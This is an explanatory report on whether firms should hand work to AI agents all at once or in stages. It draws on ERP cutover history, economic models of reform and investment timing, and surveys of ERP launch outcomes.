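# Deploying AI agents in organizations all at once or in stages

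## What it means to deploy agents all at once or in stages

An organization that wants AI agents to take over a body of work has to decide how much to hand over at a time. Suppose a firm employs 100 people in customer service. It can deploy agents all at once, routing every call, email and chat to them from a set date and closing the department. Or it can deploy them in stages, starting with one type of request, such as questions about where a parcel is, and moving on to refunds and billing disputes after seeing how the agents do. Deploying all at once produces savings sooner and avoids running two arrangements side by side. Deploying in stages costs more along the way, but the firm can find out what it got wrong while it still employs most of its staff.

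An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to instructions) to carry out multi-step work with software tools and limited human direction. A function is a body of work that an organization must keep doing, such as customer service, payroll or insurance claims handling. Companies faced a similar choice between all-at-once and staged deployment in the 1990s, when many replaced the software behind several functions together, and the record of those projects is long enough to learn from.

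### ERP systems and the cutover

The software was the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a package that runs functions such as finance, purchasing, stock and payroll on one shared database. Before such packages, a large company might keep its data in dozens or hundreds of separate systems. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, illustrates the change with a single sale. When a customer accepts a quote, a sales representative in Paris for an American computer maker presses a key. The system checks the customer's credit limit and records the order. Working backward from the delivery date, it reserves materials from stock, orders the parts it needs from suppliers and schedules assembly at a factory in Taiwan. It also credits the commission to the representative's payroll account and updates the company's ledgers and balance sheets.

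Vendors sell these packages as modules, and a company can install only some of them. The modules still depend on one another, because each reads what the others have written to the shared database. The payroll module cannot credit that commission without access to the order. If the company moves payroll to the new system in March and sales in September, then for six months someone has to maintain a temporary link between the old sales system and the new payroll, or retype the orders. TechTarget's *Big bang vs. phased ERP implementation* lists such integration work among the drawbacks of going in stages. Sharing a database also has a drawback, because a wrong entry reaches every module that reads it.

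The cutover is the moment when live work moves from the old arrangement to the new one. Use of the term varies, even within Microsoft. *Transition to new solutions successfully with the cutover process* describes the cutover as the last step before launch, while Edhi and Black, in the Microsoft training episode *Best Practices*, object that this leaves out work that begins early in the project. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing deployments because customers and employees first encounter problems with the new arrangement at the switch.

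In Microsoft's guide, the project team picks a quiet period, away from the closing of the books, and rehearses the switch several times with the same data, tools and people. Nobody can then use either system for a period usually shorter than 48 hours. The team moves the data across and checks it, and the people responsible make a "go/no-go" decision. *4.17 Develop and Execute Cutover Plan for Go-Live*, a checklist from the US General Services Administration (GSA), includes securing or shutting down the old systems among the cutover tasks. It also has a contingency plan for when managers decide against going live, which is a separate problem from going back to the old system after the switch.

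Replacing a system also changes the workforce. GSA's *Modernization and Migration Management (M3) Playbook* (2018) tells federal agencies to configure, test and deploy a "workforce design" along with the new system. This is one task among many in an ERP project, but it is most of the work in the customer service firm, where the old system consists largely of people and closing it means reassigning or dismissing them.

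### Wholesale and phased deployment

Wholesale deployment moves an entire function to agents at once. The ERP literature calls this approach a "big bang". O'Leary (2012), in *Implementing ERP Systems*, describes the full version as launching the whole suite of applications at all locations at once, with the software going from test version to daily use within days.

Phased deployment moves a function to agents in several cutovers, with time to learn between them. SAP's *ERP implementation best practices* mentions phases by department, location or user group; a firm can also go task by task. The extra trouble is worthwhile because of what the firm learns along the way. Davenport describes a chemicals company that installed its ERP system one business unit at a time. The second unit found that the software did not adequately support bulk shipments, which the first unit never made, so the team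 changed the standard configuration before continuing.

A pilot is a live trial of the agent on a small part of the work, before the organization decides whether to extend it. Parallel running means doing the same work in the old and the new way at once and comparing the results. For example, a payroll office might calculate March wages both ways and look for differences. Payroll suits this well because a second calculation does no harm as long as only one set of payments goes out. Customer service is harder to run in parallel because a customer can receive only one answer, but the firm can have an agent draft a reply that nobody sends and compare it with what the employee wrote. Between phases there may be a stage gate, a decision point at which the deployment is extended, held or rolled back depending on evidence that managers specified in advance.

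In a rollback, the organization returns live work to the previous arrangement after a cutover. The reversal cost is everything this takes, including rehiring, retraining, restoring data and clearing the backlog that has built up. A rollback only redirects future work. It cannot undo an email that a customer has read or a payment that has left the bank. For those, the organization needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund after a wrong charge.

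### Scope, speed and reversibility

Arguments about big-bang deployments tend to confuse how much work moves at once, how quickly it moves, and whether the move can be reversed. A single-step launch is often hard to reverse, as the ERP vendor NetSuite warns, but Microsoft lists a rollback plan as an ordinary part of a cutover plan. A phased project can be just as hard to undo.

A deployment can be broad in scope and fast without being hasty. O'Leary's example of a big bang is Quantum, a company that switched on 17 modules at 23 sites around the world in about a week, after six to eight months of testing. Davenport likewise writes that a speedy implementation may be wise but a rash one is not.

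A phased project can also go too fast. If the customer service firm sorts its requests into ten types and moves one type to agents every Monday, it will learn almost nothing from one move before making the next. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may take a month to complain, and a supervisor may take another week to see a pattern. By then the firm has moved four or five more types, perhaps all with the same fault. The interval between moves has to be longer than the time errors take to surface, which varies with the kind of work.

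Reversibility is the property people most often assume a phased deployment has. Suppose the firm moves one type of request to agents each month and dismisses the ten people who used to handle it. After seven months, it discovers that the agents have been misapplying a policy in every type they handle, and it has 30 people left for the work of 100. Rolling back in the first month would have meant rehiring ten people. Each step was small, but the cost of reversal grew with every phase until the deployment was close to irreversible, and no single decision made it so.

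The firm could also do the opposite, moving all ten types on one Monday but keeping all 100 employees on the payroll for three months. They would do other work, and the phone lines would be ready to switch back. If the agents failed on Wednesday, the staff could be answering calls again on Thursday. Every customer would have been exposed to the agents for those days, which a phased launch would have avoided, and the firm would pay three months of wages on top of the cost of the agents.

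How long it stays open depends on what the organization keeps. A company can store an old server, but employees who leave take institutional knowledge with them. This is what people know about doing the organization's work, much of it unwritten, such as which supplier's invoices are always wrong or which complaint usually means a billing fault. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research and consulting company Gartner, told Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, that companies rebuilding a service team must recruit and train people while restoring lost knowledge and experience.

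### Agents as tools and agents as replacements

The word "agent" covers systems that place very different demands on the firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, defines an agent as a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. Given a refund request, an agent might look up the order, find that the parcel never arrived, issue the refund, check that the payment went through and write to the customer. If the payment fails, it tries something else. The software around the model turns the model's text into these actions and can make the agent wait for a person's approval. Autonomy, in this usage, is the degree to which the agent can choose and carry out actions independently.

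Much of what companies call AI deployment gives staff a tool but leaves the function with them. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. A person still receives the request and notices if the result is odd. When an agent takes over the whole function, it receives the request first, and no employee sees it unless the firm arranges a check. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), in a passage on sequencing, therefore recommends tighter governance for an agent that acts than for an assistant that only suggests. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes a recurring failure among smaller companies, which buy agents as they would software, with a licence and a short training link, when they need to design the whole arrangement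 of work around the tool.

An agent's role can fall between tool and replacement, and a firm can use these intermediate roles as phases. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes a progression in which agents first make recommendations and people decide. People and agents then work jointly, then agents carry out constrained tasks under human review, and finally agents act with more freedom within auditable rules. ERP has no close equivalent, because a ledger is either live or not. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) found practitioners already turning to staged rollouts after errors and delays had damaged users' confidence. These rollouts start with simple tasks and gradually widen the agents' autonomy.

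The choice is pressing in late 2026 because agents are now good enough that deploying them all at once looks feasible. Reid and colleagues date the start of rapid improvement to late 2024 and find it strongest in software engineering, where a program can check the output and mistakes show quickly. Agents do worst where no such check exists, as in law or long-range planning. An agent that can do a task may also not do it consistently. Even so, organizations already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write production code. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 customer service leaders, 31% had made or were planning frontline layoffs in response to AI.

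A California law limits some companies' ability to switch to agents all at once, because they must keep some human customer service staff however well the agents perform. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reported that when a customer asks for a person, AB 1609 requires a large business to try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes, or else to schedule the conversation. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

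### Why ERP is the precedent, and what the evidence can show

ERP projects resemble agent deployments in the ways that matter most for a cutover. They affected the same functions, including payroll and order management, and they made companies change how people worked. Davenport observes that companies used to choose software to fit the way they did business, but with ERP they often had to change the business to fit the software. Some projects also reduced staff. *The Enterprise System Experience* (Markus and Tanis, 2000) cites one that allowed a 70% cut in accounting personnel. The same paper quotes a figure that about 40% of companies with annual revenues above $1 billion had installed an ERP system by 1998.

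The comparison is limited because conventional accounting software applies the same rule to the same entry every time, while agents, as Reid and colleagues note, sometimes fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks or respond differently when the wording changes slightly. The ERP record is therefore better evidence about organizations that are changing systems than about the agents themselves.

Surveys of ERP projects are the only evidence that compares many launches of both kinds, and so the only evidence on whether big bangs generally do worse. But companies choose their own method, and if small, simple organizations favour the big bang, good results may reflect their simplicity. Success is also hard to define. Markus and Tanis cite a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 89% of companies called their projects successful, though only a quarter had obtained and quantified all the benefits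 they planned. They also spoke to executives and consultants about companies whose launches were disastrous but whose later benefits were high, and about others that launched acceptably but could not identify any benefit. The same projects can therefore rank differently in a survey about their first three months than in one conducted three years later.

Official inquiries into failed launches record details that surveys lack, such as who knew what before the switch and why nobody went back to the old system. But governments rarely investigate successful launches, so inquiries can't show how often launches fail. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which changing everything at once is worthwhile, but not whether a particular firm meets them. Studies of lost skills help show how hard it would be to reverse a deployment, though most concern people who left or stopped practising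 for reasons unrelated to language models.

Tests of agents measure the technology itself on tasks that researchers chose, and new models can make the scores obsolete within months. Reports from companies that handed work to agents cover decisions most like the customer service firm's. But these reports are recent, and the companies usually decide what to disclose, including how many people they rehired.

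## Theory of when changing everything at once pays

In economic theory, making a change in stages provides information but delays the full change and leaves old and new ways of working side by side for a time. A model with invented numbers illustrates when the information is worth these drawbacks, and much of the published theory amounts to changing one of the model's assumptions.

### A model with ten request types

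The customer service firm from the earlier example handles ten types of request, all of equal size. Its managers think there is a 0.7 probability that agents can do the work. We assume for now that the agents either succeed at all ten types or fail at all ten. Success is worth 10 points per type. Failure costs 5 points per type in lost customers and corrected errors, and returning the work to people adds a reversal cost of 15 points per type.

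If the firm hands over everything at once, it gains 10 points on each type with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. The expected value is 7 − 6 = 1 point per type, or 10 points for all ten.

The firm could instead pilot the agents on one type, which would still be worth an expected 1 point. Assume the pilot correctly shows whether the agents work. If they fail, the other nine types stay with the staff, and the firm neither gains nor loses on them. If they succeed, the firm extends them to the other nine, each of which earns 9 points because the benefit arrives later. Each of the nine is therefore worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 points in expectation. Running two arrangements side by side subtracts 10 points whether or not the pilot succeeds. The total is 1 + 9 × 6.3 − 10 = 47.7 points, almost five times the value of the wholesale launch.

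That lead depends heavily on how much the firm loses by going back. If it lost nothing by going back, a failed type would lower the total by only 5 points. The wholesale launch would then be worth 55 points and the phased one 52.2, so the firm should hand over everything at once and see the results.

| Reversal cost per type | Wholesale | Phased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 52.2 |
| 1 | 52 | 51.9 |
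| 5 | 40 | 50.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 47.7 |

The wholesale and phased totals are equal when reversing the change loses about 1 point per type, a tenth of the gain from success. A larger loss lowers the wholesale total quickly but barely changes the phased total, because wholesale deployment exposes all ten types to it and phased deployment exposes only the pilot.

The better choice also depends on the probability of success. With the reversal cost back at 15, the wholesale launch is better once that probability passes about 0.9, so a firm that has good reason to be 95% sure should not pay for a pilot. Below two thirds, the wholesale launch loses money on average, but the phased launch remains worthwhile down to about 0.27 because it mainly risks one type and the cost of the trial.

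A real pilot can produce the wrong result, and pilots of agents may do so for reasons specific to agents. Suppose a failing system passes the pilot with probability q. If it passes, the firm extends it to nine more types and loses 20 points on each, or 180 in all. The system has a 0.3 chance of being a failing one, so the phased total falls by 0.3 × 180 × q, to 47.7 − 54q. The phased rollout loses its lead over the wholesale launch when q reaches about 0.7. By this arithmetic even a mediocre pilot is worth running, since one that misses half of all failing systems still leaves the phased total at 20.7, about twice the wholesale figure.

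The result depends more on the assumption that all ten types succeed or fail together. If instead each type has an independent 0.7 chance of success, because refunds and parcel questions call for different abilities, a pilot on parcel questions provides no information about refunds. The firm then extends the agents without knowing whether they will work on the other types, and it loses points to the delay and to running the old and new systems side by side. It ends with −6.3 points, compared with 10 for launching everything at once.

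The firm can fix this by piloting the agents on a tenth of the requests of every type. If that tenth is enough to show which types work, the firm can extend the agents to only those types, and the expected total is again 47.7. A pilot on a small share of all the work is therefore more robust than a pilot on all the work in one area, provided that the firm can split each type of work.

### Dewatripont and Roland's model of reform

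After 1989, governments in Eastern Europe faced this problem on a far larger scale. They had to free prices, sell state firms and build new institutions, and economists disagreed about whether they should make these changes all at once. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) modelled the decision and became a standard reference for the case for gradual reform.

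In the model, a government has a package of two reforms, which it can introduce together (the "big bang") or one after the other. The reforms are complementary, meaning that each works better when the other is in place. Freeing prices, for example, does less good while state monopolies still set them. Doing only half the package is therefore painful. *Transition*, a set of university lecture slides by Grigoriadis, presents a formal version in which it is worse than going back, even with the losses that reversal brings. A government that has introduced the first reform must therefore either introduce the second or reverse the first.

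The choice between reforming all at once and in stages depends largely on whether the government knows how the package will turn out. If it knew, it would reject a bad package outright and introduce a good one in full, since pausing halfway only does harm. If it does not know but can reverse the reforms without loss, introducing everything at once is still best, because the government can undo whatever fails. Gradual reform has an advantage when the outcome is uncertain and reversal causes losses. The first reform then gives information about the whole package, and the government loses less by turning back after one step than after two.

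Grigoriadis splits the difference between the two strategies into three parts:

value of gradual reform − value of big bang = option value of early reversal − interim suffering − cost of delay

The option value is what the government saves, on average, by being able to turn back early. Interim suffering is the harm done while half the package is in place. The customer service firm's numbers fit the same equation. Its option value is 54 points, from a 0.3 chance of avoiding a 180-point loss. Subtracting 10 for running two arrangements and 6.3 for delay leaves 37.7, which equals the gap between 47.7 and 10.

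The choice between a big bang and gradual reform also depends on the kind of uncertainty. A government may be sure that a reform will benefit 60% of the population without knowing which 60%. Grigoriadis shows that when this is the only uncertainty, the big bang is at least as good as gradual reform, because the first step reveals nothing about whether the package works. The same holds for a firm that is sure its agents can do the job and unsure only about which employees will lose out. Staging may be kinder to those employees, but in the model it has no informational benefit.

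Gradual reform also has a political advantage. Dewatripont and Roland find that it may be easier to start, since people will accept a first step they can still reverse. They recommend ordering the steps so that early ones create supporters for later ones. A manager could apply this by first giving agents the requests that staff most dislike handling. The working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland (1993), adds that gradual reform may be harder to reverse once complete. Under a big bang, investors can hold back until they see whether the reforms last, and their caution weakens the reforms. Investors can respond more strongly to gradual reform, which helps the changes last.

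Lock-in is welcome in that setting because the reforms are meant to last, but it is a danger for a firm testing agents. It makes the deployment harder to reverse, and reversal already gets harder as staff leave with each phase.

### How likely a reversal has to be

The theory doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to justify going slowly. In *On the speed of economic reform*, Merlevede and Schoors (2005) examined this question with data from 25 countries leaving central planning. They used an index on which 1 stands for a planned economy and 4.3 for a market economy, and estimated how changes in the index affected growth. New reforms reduced growth at first, while reforms already in place raised it and attracted foreign investment. Reversing reforms also reduced growth.

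They then simulated an average country on each path. Without a reversal, output under the big bang starts lower than under gradual reform but overtakes it after four years. They also simulated a reversal in which a government takes the index back to 2 in the third year, from 3.3 under the big bang and from 2.2 under gradual reform. Output shrinks that year by 13.5% under the big bang and by 8% under gradual reform. The next year it shrinks by another 15% under the big bang, as the country repeats its large early reforms, and by 4.4% under gradual reform.

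Merlevede and Schoors used such paths to calculate the probability of reversal at which a government should switch to gradual reform. For a government that cares only about output at the end of the transition, that probability is between 0.41 and 0.52, depending on the year of the reversal. For one that also counts output during the transition, it is between 0.26 and 0.31, or between 0.22 and 0.28 if the government discounts later years. Reversals occurred in 12 of the 25 countries.

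Those thresholds are fairly low, but the method favours gradual reform in two ways. First, Merlevede and Schoors assume that a reversal does more damage the larger it is and the more reform is already in place, so a failed big bang is bound to be very harmful. They estimated the strength of this effect and found it statistically significant, but they chose its form beforehand. Second, they give both strategies the same probability of reversal. The comparison changes if a half-finished reform is more likely to collapse because people suffer before they see the benefit. The index also consists of expert ratings, and any fall in it counts as a reversal, whether a government gave up on markets or corrected a mistake.

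The decision-maker's time horizon can outweigh all of this. If an election falls within the first four years, while output is still lower under the big bang than under gradual reform, a government that voters judge on output prefers gradual reform even with no risk of reversal. But voters can't see how the other approach would have gone, and if they consider only whether the economy is growing again, the big bang does better because growth returns sooner. Managers face similar pressures. Given the same facts about the agents, a manager will be drawn to a wholesale launch if the board looks at this year's savings, but to a pilot if it looks at this year's complaints.

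Erbas (2002), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, reaches a similar condition for cases in which decision makers cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. Gradual reform may be better if some of the reforms are not certain to succeed and the losses from waiting do not outweigh the losses from reversal. Despite this agreement on the condition, Iwasaki and Suzuki (2015) found no sign in their literature review, *25 Years of the Transition Strategy Debate*, that supporters of rapid and gradual reform were converging on policy.

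### Practices that work badly when mixed

The main argument for changing everything at once is complementarity. The ten-type model reduces it to a single 10-point penalty for running two arrangements, but in some organizations mixing the old and new ways is much worse than using either alone.

If a firm pays employees a bonus for keeping calls short and then gives the easy requests to AI agents, the remaining calls will be long and difficult. Bonuses will fall although nobody is working less hard, and the best employees may leave just when the firm most needs them. A new bonus scheme might suit the new mix of work as well as the old scheme suited the old one, but moving the requests without changing the pay is worse than changing neither.

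*The Matrix of Change* (Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne, 1997) gives managers a way to find such interactions before they start making changes. Its example is MacroMed, a pseudonym for a large medical products manufacturer that had invested in computer-controlled machinery to make a wider variety of goods.

The first step is to list existing practices and their planned replacements. MacroMed's old factory used equipment dedicated to particular products, held large stocks of part-finished goods, paid workers by the piece and kept the line running no matter what. The new factory was to use flexible machines, keep stocks low, pay workers a flat wage and have them stop the line when something was wrong.

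Next, managers compare the practices within each list in pairs. They enter a plus where one practice makes the other more effective and a minus where they interfere. Piece rates and an unbroken production run get a plus, because both reward volume. So do flexible machines and low stocks, since a factory that can switch products quickly has less need to store them. A list full of pluses describes a coherent system, which is hard to change one piece at a time.

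The third step is to compare the old practices with the new ones in a grid called the transition matrix. A plus means an old practice helps a new one take hold, and a minus means it gets in the way. For example, piece rates clash with low stocks because they pay workers more for making more goods, even ones nobody has ordered. Finally, managers ask the people affected how much each practice matters to them, on a scale from −2 to +2, which shows where to expect support and resistance.

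Managers can use the completed grids to decide how fast, in what order and where to make the change. If the new practices do not reinforce one another, the plan needs work. If the new practices are mostly compatible with the old ones, the company can proceed step by step, starting with the changes that help the rest. When the old practices reinforce one another and so do the new ones, but the two sets mostly conflict, the old system will keep interfering with a gradual change in the same factory, so managers should consider moving quickly or starting at a new site.

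MacroMed was in that last position. Its new machines disappointed managers at first because workers had, in good faith, kept their old habits. One worker explained that the key to productivity was not stopping the machine to change products, which had been sound advice for the old equipment. The new machines were flexible enough to be run the same way, so stocks piled up and the factory never produced the expected variety of products. Management eventually moved the machines to a new site with a handpicked group of young employees who did not know the old ways. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

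The case supports changing practices together, but not across the whole company at once, since MacroMed changed everything at only one site. The customer service firm could likewise move all ten types of request in one region, along with the pay scheme, supervision and refund rules, while other regions carry on as before. Unlike staging by task, staging by place keeps complementary practices together. It works less well when the places depend on one another, as business units do when they share an ERP database.

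MacroMed's new equipment looked like a failure in the old factory, which shows that a trial can also be too pessimistic. In the model, a firm whose working system fails the pilot forgoes nine successes worth 9 points each. If such a failure has probability r, the phased plan's expected total drops by 0.7 × 81 × r, or 56.7r. The phased plan loses its lead when r is about two thirds, even before counting the pilot's own losses. If a firm tries agents within its old arrangement and gets poor results, the arrangement may be the cause.

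In the model, the loss from running two arrangements at once would have to rise from 10 points to 47.7 to justify the wholesale launch. That is close to half of the 100 points that complete success would earn. The mixed state therefore has to destroy much of the value of the change, as it more or less did at MacroMed, and not just cause friction and inconvenience.

Recent models of AI at work show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps in which a weak step can spoil the product. Neighbouring AI steps are complements, so a firm may automate a whole chain at once. It may even give AI a step that a person does better, because AI already performs the steps before and after it. For instance, if the lookup and payment in a refund are automated, having a person approve the amount may add a delay that outweighs the person's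 better judgement. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) likewise finds that as AI becomes cheaper or less risky, the least costly division of labour changes in jumps.

Automating several steps of one chain at once still falls far short of automating a whole function. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because the last gains in accuracy cost disproportionately more than the first. If the best final arrangement has agents handling seven types of request and people handling three, a firm that launches agents on all ten has to pay to return three to people, while a firm that deploys in stages can stop at seven.

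### When more uncertainty favours a single step

*The Value of Flexibility in Sequencing Irreversible Investment* (Kort, Murto and Pawlina, 2005) proves that, for a certain kind of investment, greater uncertainty makes a single large investment more attractive than two smaller ones. A firm that knows less therefore should not always take smaller steps.

The firm in the model can build a project all at once or in two stages. Its profit depends on the market, which tends to grow but fluctuates at random, and it invests when conditions are good enough. Two stages cost more in total than one, but they let the firm time each stage separately. It can build the more profitable half early and wait for a stronger market before building the rest, or never build it.

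The question is how much extra the firm should be willing to pay for this flexibility. Let γ be the first stage's share of the revenue and α its share of the cost. The highest acceptable ratio of the two-stage cost to the one-stage cost is

κ̂ = [γ(γ/α)^(β−1) + (1−γ)((1−γ)/(1−α))^(β−1)]^(1/(β−1))

where β is a number above 1 that falls as the market becomes more volatile. Suppose the first stage brings 60% of the revenue for 40% of the cost, the market grows by 2% a year on average, and the firm discounts future income at 6%. With volatility of 10% a year, β is about 2.3 and the firm should accept two stages if they cost up to 19% more than one. At 30% volatility, β is about 1.5 and the acceptable premium falls to 12%.

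Kort and colleagues explain the result by noting that building in stages lets a firm time each stage precisely. In a calm, slowly growing market, the best times for the two stages may be years apart, so a firm that builds everything at once will build one half too early or the other too late. In a turbulent market, conditions soon change whatever time the firm picks, so precise timing gains it little and the saving from building everything at once matters more.

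This model leaves out the reason for running a pilot, because the firm learns nothing from its first stage. The market moves the same way whether or not the firm has invested, and the firm can observe it for free. The first stage cannot turn out to be badly designed, and the firm cannot undo either stage. Kort and colleagues do mention a case in which learning from one technology makes the next cheaper to adopt, but they treat that learning as a known discount on the second stage, not as evidence of whether the technology works.

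The result therefore applies to uncertainties that a firm can observe without trying the agents, such as the price of computing or the number of customers who will call next year. It does not apply to whether agents will misapply the firm's refund policy, because the firm has to run them, or at least test them on its own cases, to find out.

In this model, the firm invests all at once, but only after the market justifies the whole project, and it waits longer when the market is more volatile. With the numbers above, it invests when the expected revenue is worth 1.8 times the cost at low volatility and 3.1 times the cost at high volatility. The result therefore supports launching everything next month only if the expected revenue has reached that threshold by then.

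### Waiting while the technology improves

Waiting belongs in the comparison because agents are improving quickly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from the venture investor Omega Venture Partners, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait until the next period. A firm that deploys pays a cost it cannot recover and captures only a fraction ρ of later improvements. This fraction is high if the firm can easily swap one model for another, and low if it has built its procedures around the quirks of the current one.

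In this model, uncertainty helps firms that hold back. Suppose deployment costs 12 and next year's technology will bring in 15 for certain. Waiting is then worth 3. If the technology will instead bring in either 5 or 25 with equal probability, the average is still 15, but the firm can decline to deploy in the bad case and gain 13 in the good one, so waiting is worth 6.5. Uncertainty also raises the value of a pilot, because the firm can abandon it. It doesn't raise the value of deploying today, because a firm that has already committed can't avoid the bad outcomes.

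Tewari's model and Kort and colleagues' model are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because they compare different choices. In Tewari's model, a firm either deploys immediately or keeps its options open. In Kort and colleagues' model, the firm can wait under either plan, and chooses only whether to invest once or twice when it does invest. A firm could follow both models by waiting while the technology is unsettled and then making one large change.

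Faster progress can also make deploying today less attractive relative to waiting. If we ignore what the firm would learn by deploying, Tewari's condition implies that this happens when ρ, the share of future improvements the installed system would capture, is lower than the probability that adopting later will be profitable. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and that probability is 0.8, an extra point of expected progress adds 0.8 to the value of waiting but only 0.5 to the value of deploying now. If ρ were 0.9, the extra point would add more to the value of deploying now.

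Tewari finds that a pilot beats waiting only when the capability the firm builds is worth more than the pilot costs. That capability includes preparing data, redesigning procedures and learning to judge the agents' output, and it must carry over to full deployment. A demonstration that a vendor runs on its own data builds very little of it. A firm can learn more from full deployment than from a pilot because it faces real conditions, and if those lessons are valuable enough, they can make deploying now the better choice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a related choice for society, which can learn about a dangerous technology by using it, at the risk of irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

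### The quantities that decide the question

For a firm choosing between a pilot and a wholesale launch, these arguments come down to one inequality. The pilot is the better choice when

f × (1 − q) × L > D + C + (1 − f) × r × G

The left side is the loss that a pilot prevents. It depends on the probability f that the system will fail, the probability q that a failing system passes the pilot anyway, and the loss L, including the cost of reversal, on all the work that the firm would otherwise have moved. The right side is the sum of the expected cost of delay D, the cost C of running a mixed arrangement, and the cost of false alarms. The cost of false alarms is the probability that the system works, times the probability r that a working system fails the pilot, times the gain G that the firm then gives up. With the original numbers and a perfect pilot, the left side is 54 and the right side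 is 16.3.

A firm can estimate the cost of delay from the savings it expects, and the grids in the Matrix of Change give some idea of the cost of mixing. The chance of failure and the reliability of the pilot are harder to estimate, particularly for a firm that has never used agents. Enthusiasm is likely to make both estimates too optimistic, since a manager who is sure that the agents will work is also likely to be lenient in deciding whether they passed.

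The reversal cost inside L is partly the firm's own choice. Suppose the firm keeps its staff on after a wholesale launch, and this cuts the reversal cost from 15 points per type to 1. The launch is then worth 52 points before the staff's wages. If those wages come to less than 42 points, keeping the staff is better than launching without them. Keeping them makes a wholesale launch much safer in this example, but the launch beats the pilot only if their wages come to less than 4.3 points.

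## Surveys of ERP projects and whether simultaneous launches did worse

Researchers have surveyed companies about their ERP projects since the late 1990s, and a few of the surveys asked how each company had launched its system. In the survey that compares results most directly, companies that launched several modules together did no worse than those that phased them in. But that survey is small, and only two of its companies launched everything at once.

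### A survey of US manufacturers

In *Enterprise resource planning* (2002), Mabert, Soni and Venkataramanan began with detailed case studies of 12 manufacturers. Those that launched several key modules together took less time than those that added a few at a time. To see whether this and other patterns held more widely, the researchers mailed a questionnaire in October 2000 to 270 US companies picked at random from a list of about 2,700 ERP users. They received 75 usable responses, from firms with annual revenues between $30 million and $32 billion.

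About half the firms (52%) launched several key modules at once, which Mabert and colleagues call a "mini big bang". The survey therefore mostly compares larger steps with smaller ones. Each column of the table shows the percentage of firms in that group that took the step listed on the left.

| | On time | Late | On or under budget | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched several key modules together | 65% | 47% | 59% | 44% |
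| Made major modifications to the software | 11% | 53% | 23% | 56% |
| Used an accelerated method | 89% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Had executives strongly involved in planning | 89% | 47% | 77% | 42% |

The first row shows that 65% of on-time projects were joint launches, not that 65% of joint launches finished on time. Most projects of both kinds were late. If we apply the row's percentages to the 16 on-time and 47 late projects in the researchers' statistical models, about 32% of joint launches finished on time, compared with 18% of the rest. By the same method, about 54% of joint launches finished on budget, compared with 39% of the rest.

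Neither difference is statistically significant. There are so few projects that the 18-point gap in the first row has a margin of error of about 27 points. Joint launches may have been far more common among on-time projects than late ones, or slightly less common.

Mabert and colleagues also used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. They built two models of lateness and two of overspending, using a procedure that kept only the factors that improved the prediction. The procedure kept major modification of the software in all four models and launch strategy in none. Most companies underestimate how much work it takes to modify a package whose modules depend on one another.

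The models are fragile, however. The best model of lateness classified 92% of projects correctly, but guessing "late" every time would have been right for 75%. It used six factors even though only 16 projects had finished on time, and the researchers tested it on the same data they had used to build it. Some of the results are also odd. Projects that trained all users tended to finish late, perhaps because companies had not allowed enough time for the training. In the budget models, projects that told the whole company about progress tended to overspend. The absence of launch strategy from these models is therefore weak evidence that it makes no difference, since the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

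### What finishing on time leaves out

Each company in the survey judged its project against its own schedule. A firm that planned a one-year simultaneous launch and finished in a year counted as on time, while a firm that planned to move one site at a time over three years and took three and a half counted as late, even if every site switched smoothly. Phased projects also have more deadlines to miss, and the measure leaves out what companies learn along the way.

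Schedules and budgets also don't measure how well a company ran after the switch. A project can finish on time and still leave customers without their orders the following week. Even a successful installation may not last. Markus et al. (2000) cite a company that shut down a working ERP system after a merger.

The survey also had little chance of including firms that had given up on a system or gone out of business, because 77 of the 78 companies that replied had already installed theirs. If simultaneous launches usually go well but occasionally cause a disaster, such a survey would record the good results and miss many of the disasters.

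### Which firms launch at once

The comparison can be distorted because companies choose their own launch method. Suppose 100 well-prepared firms and 100 badly prepared ones install ERP systems, and half of the well-prepared firms but only a tenth of the others finish on time, whichever method they use. If 60 of the well-prepared firms and 30 of the others choose a simultaneous launch, then 33 of the 90 simultaneous launches finish on time (37%), against 27 of the 110 phased ones (25%). The 12-point gap exists only because better-prepared firms were more likely to choose a simultaneous launch.

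Preparation varied widely among the US manufacturers. All of the on-time firms had the necessary technology in place beforehand, compared with 63% of the late ones. If confident, well-organized firms prefer to launch several modules together, the survey makes joint launches look better than they are. It could also make them look worse than they are, if firms turn to joint launches when they are short of time.

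Firm size could have the same effect if small firms tend to launch everything at once while large ones go in stages. Johansson and Sudzina (2008), in *ERP Systems Implementation*, looked for this pattern among 144 companies in Denmark, Slovakia and Slovenia. About 51% launched all modules at the same time, 28% added one module at a time, and 21% piloted one module and then launched the rest together.

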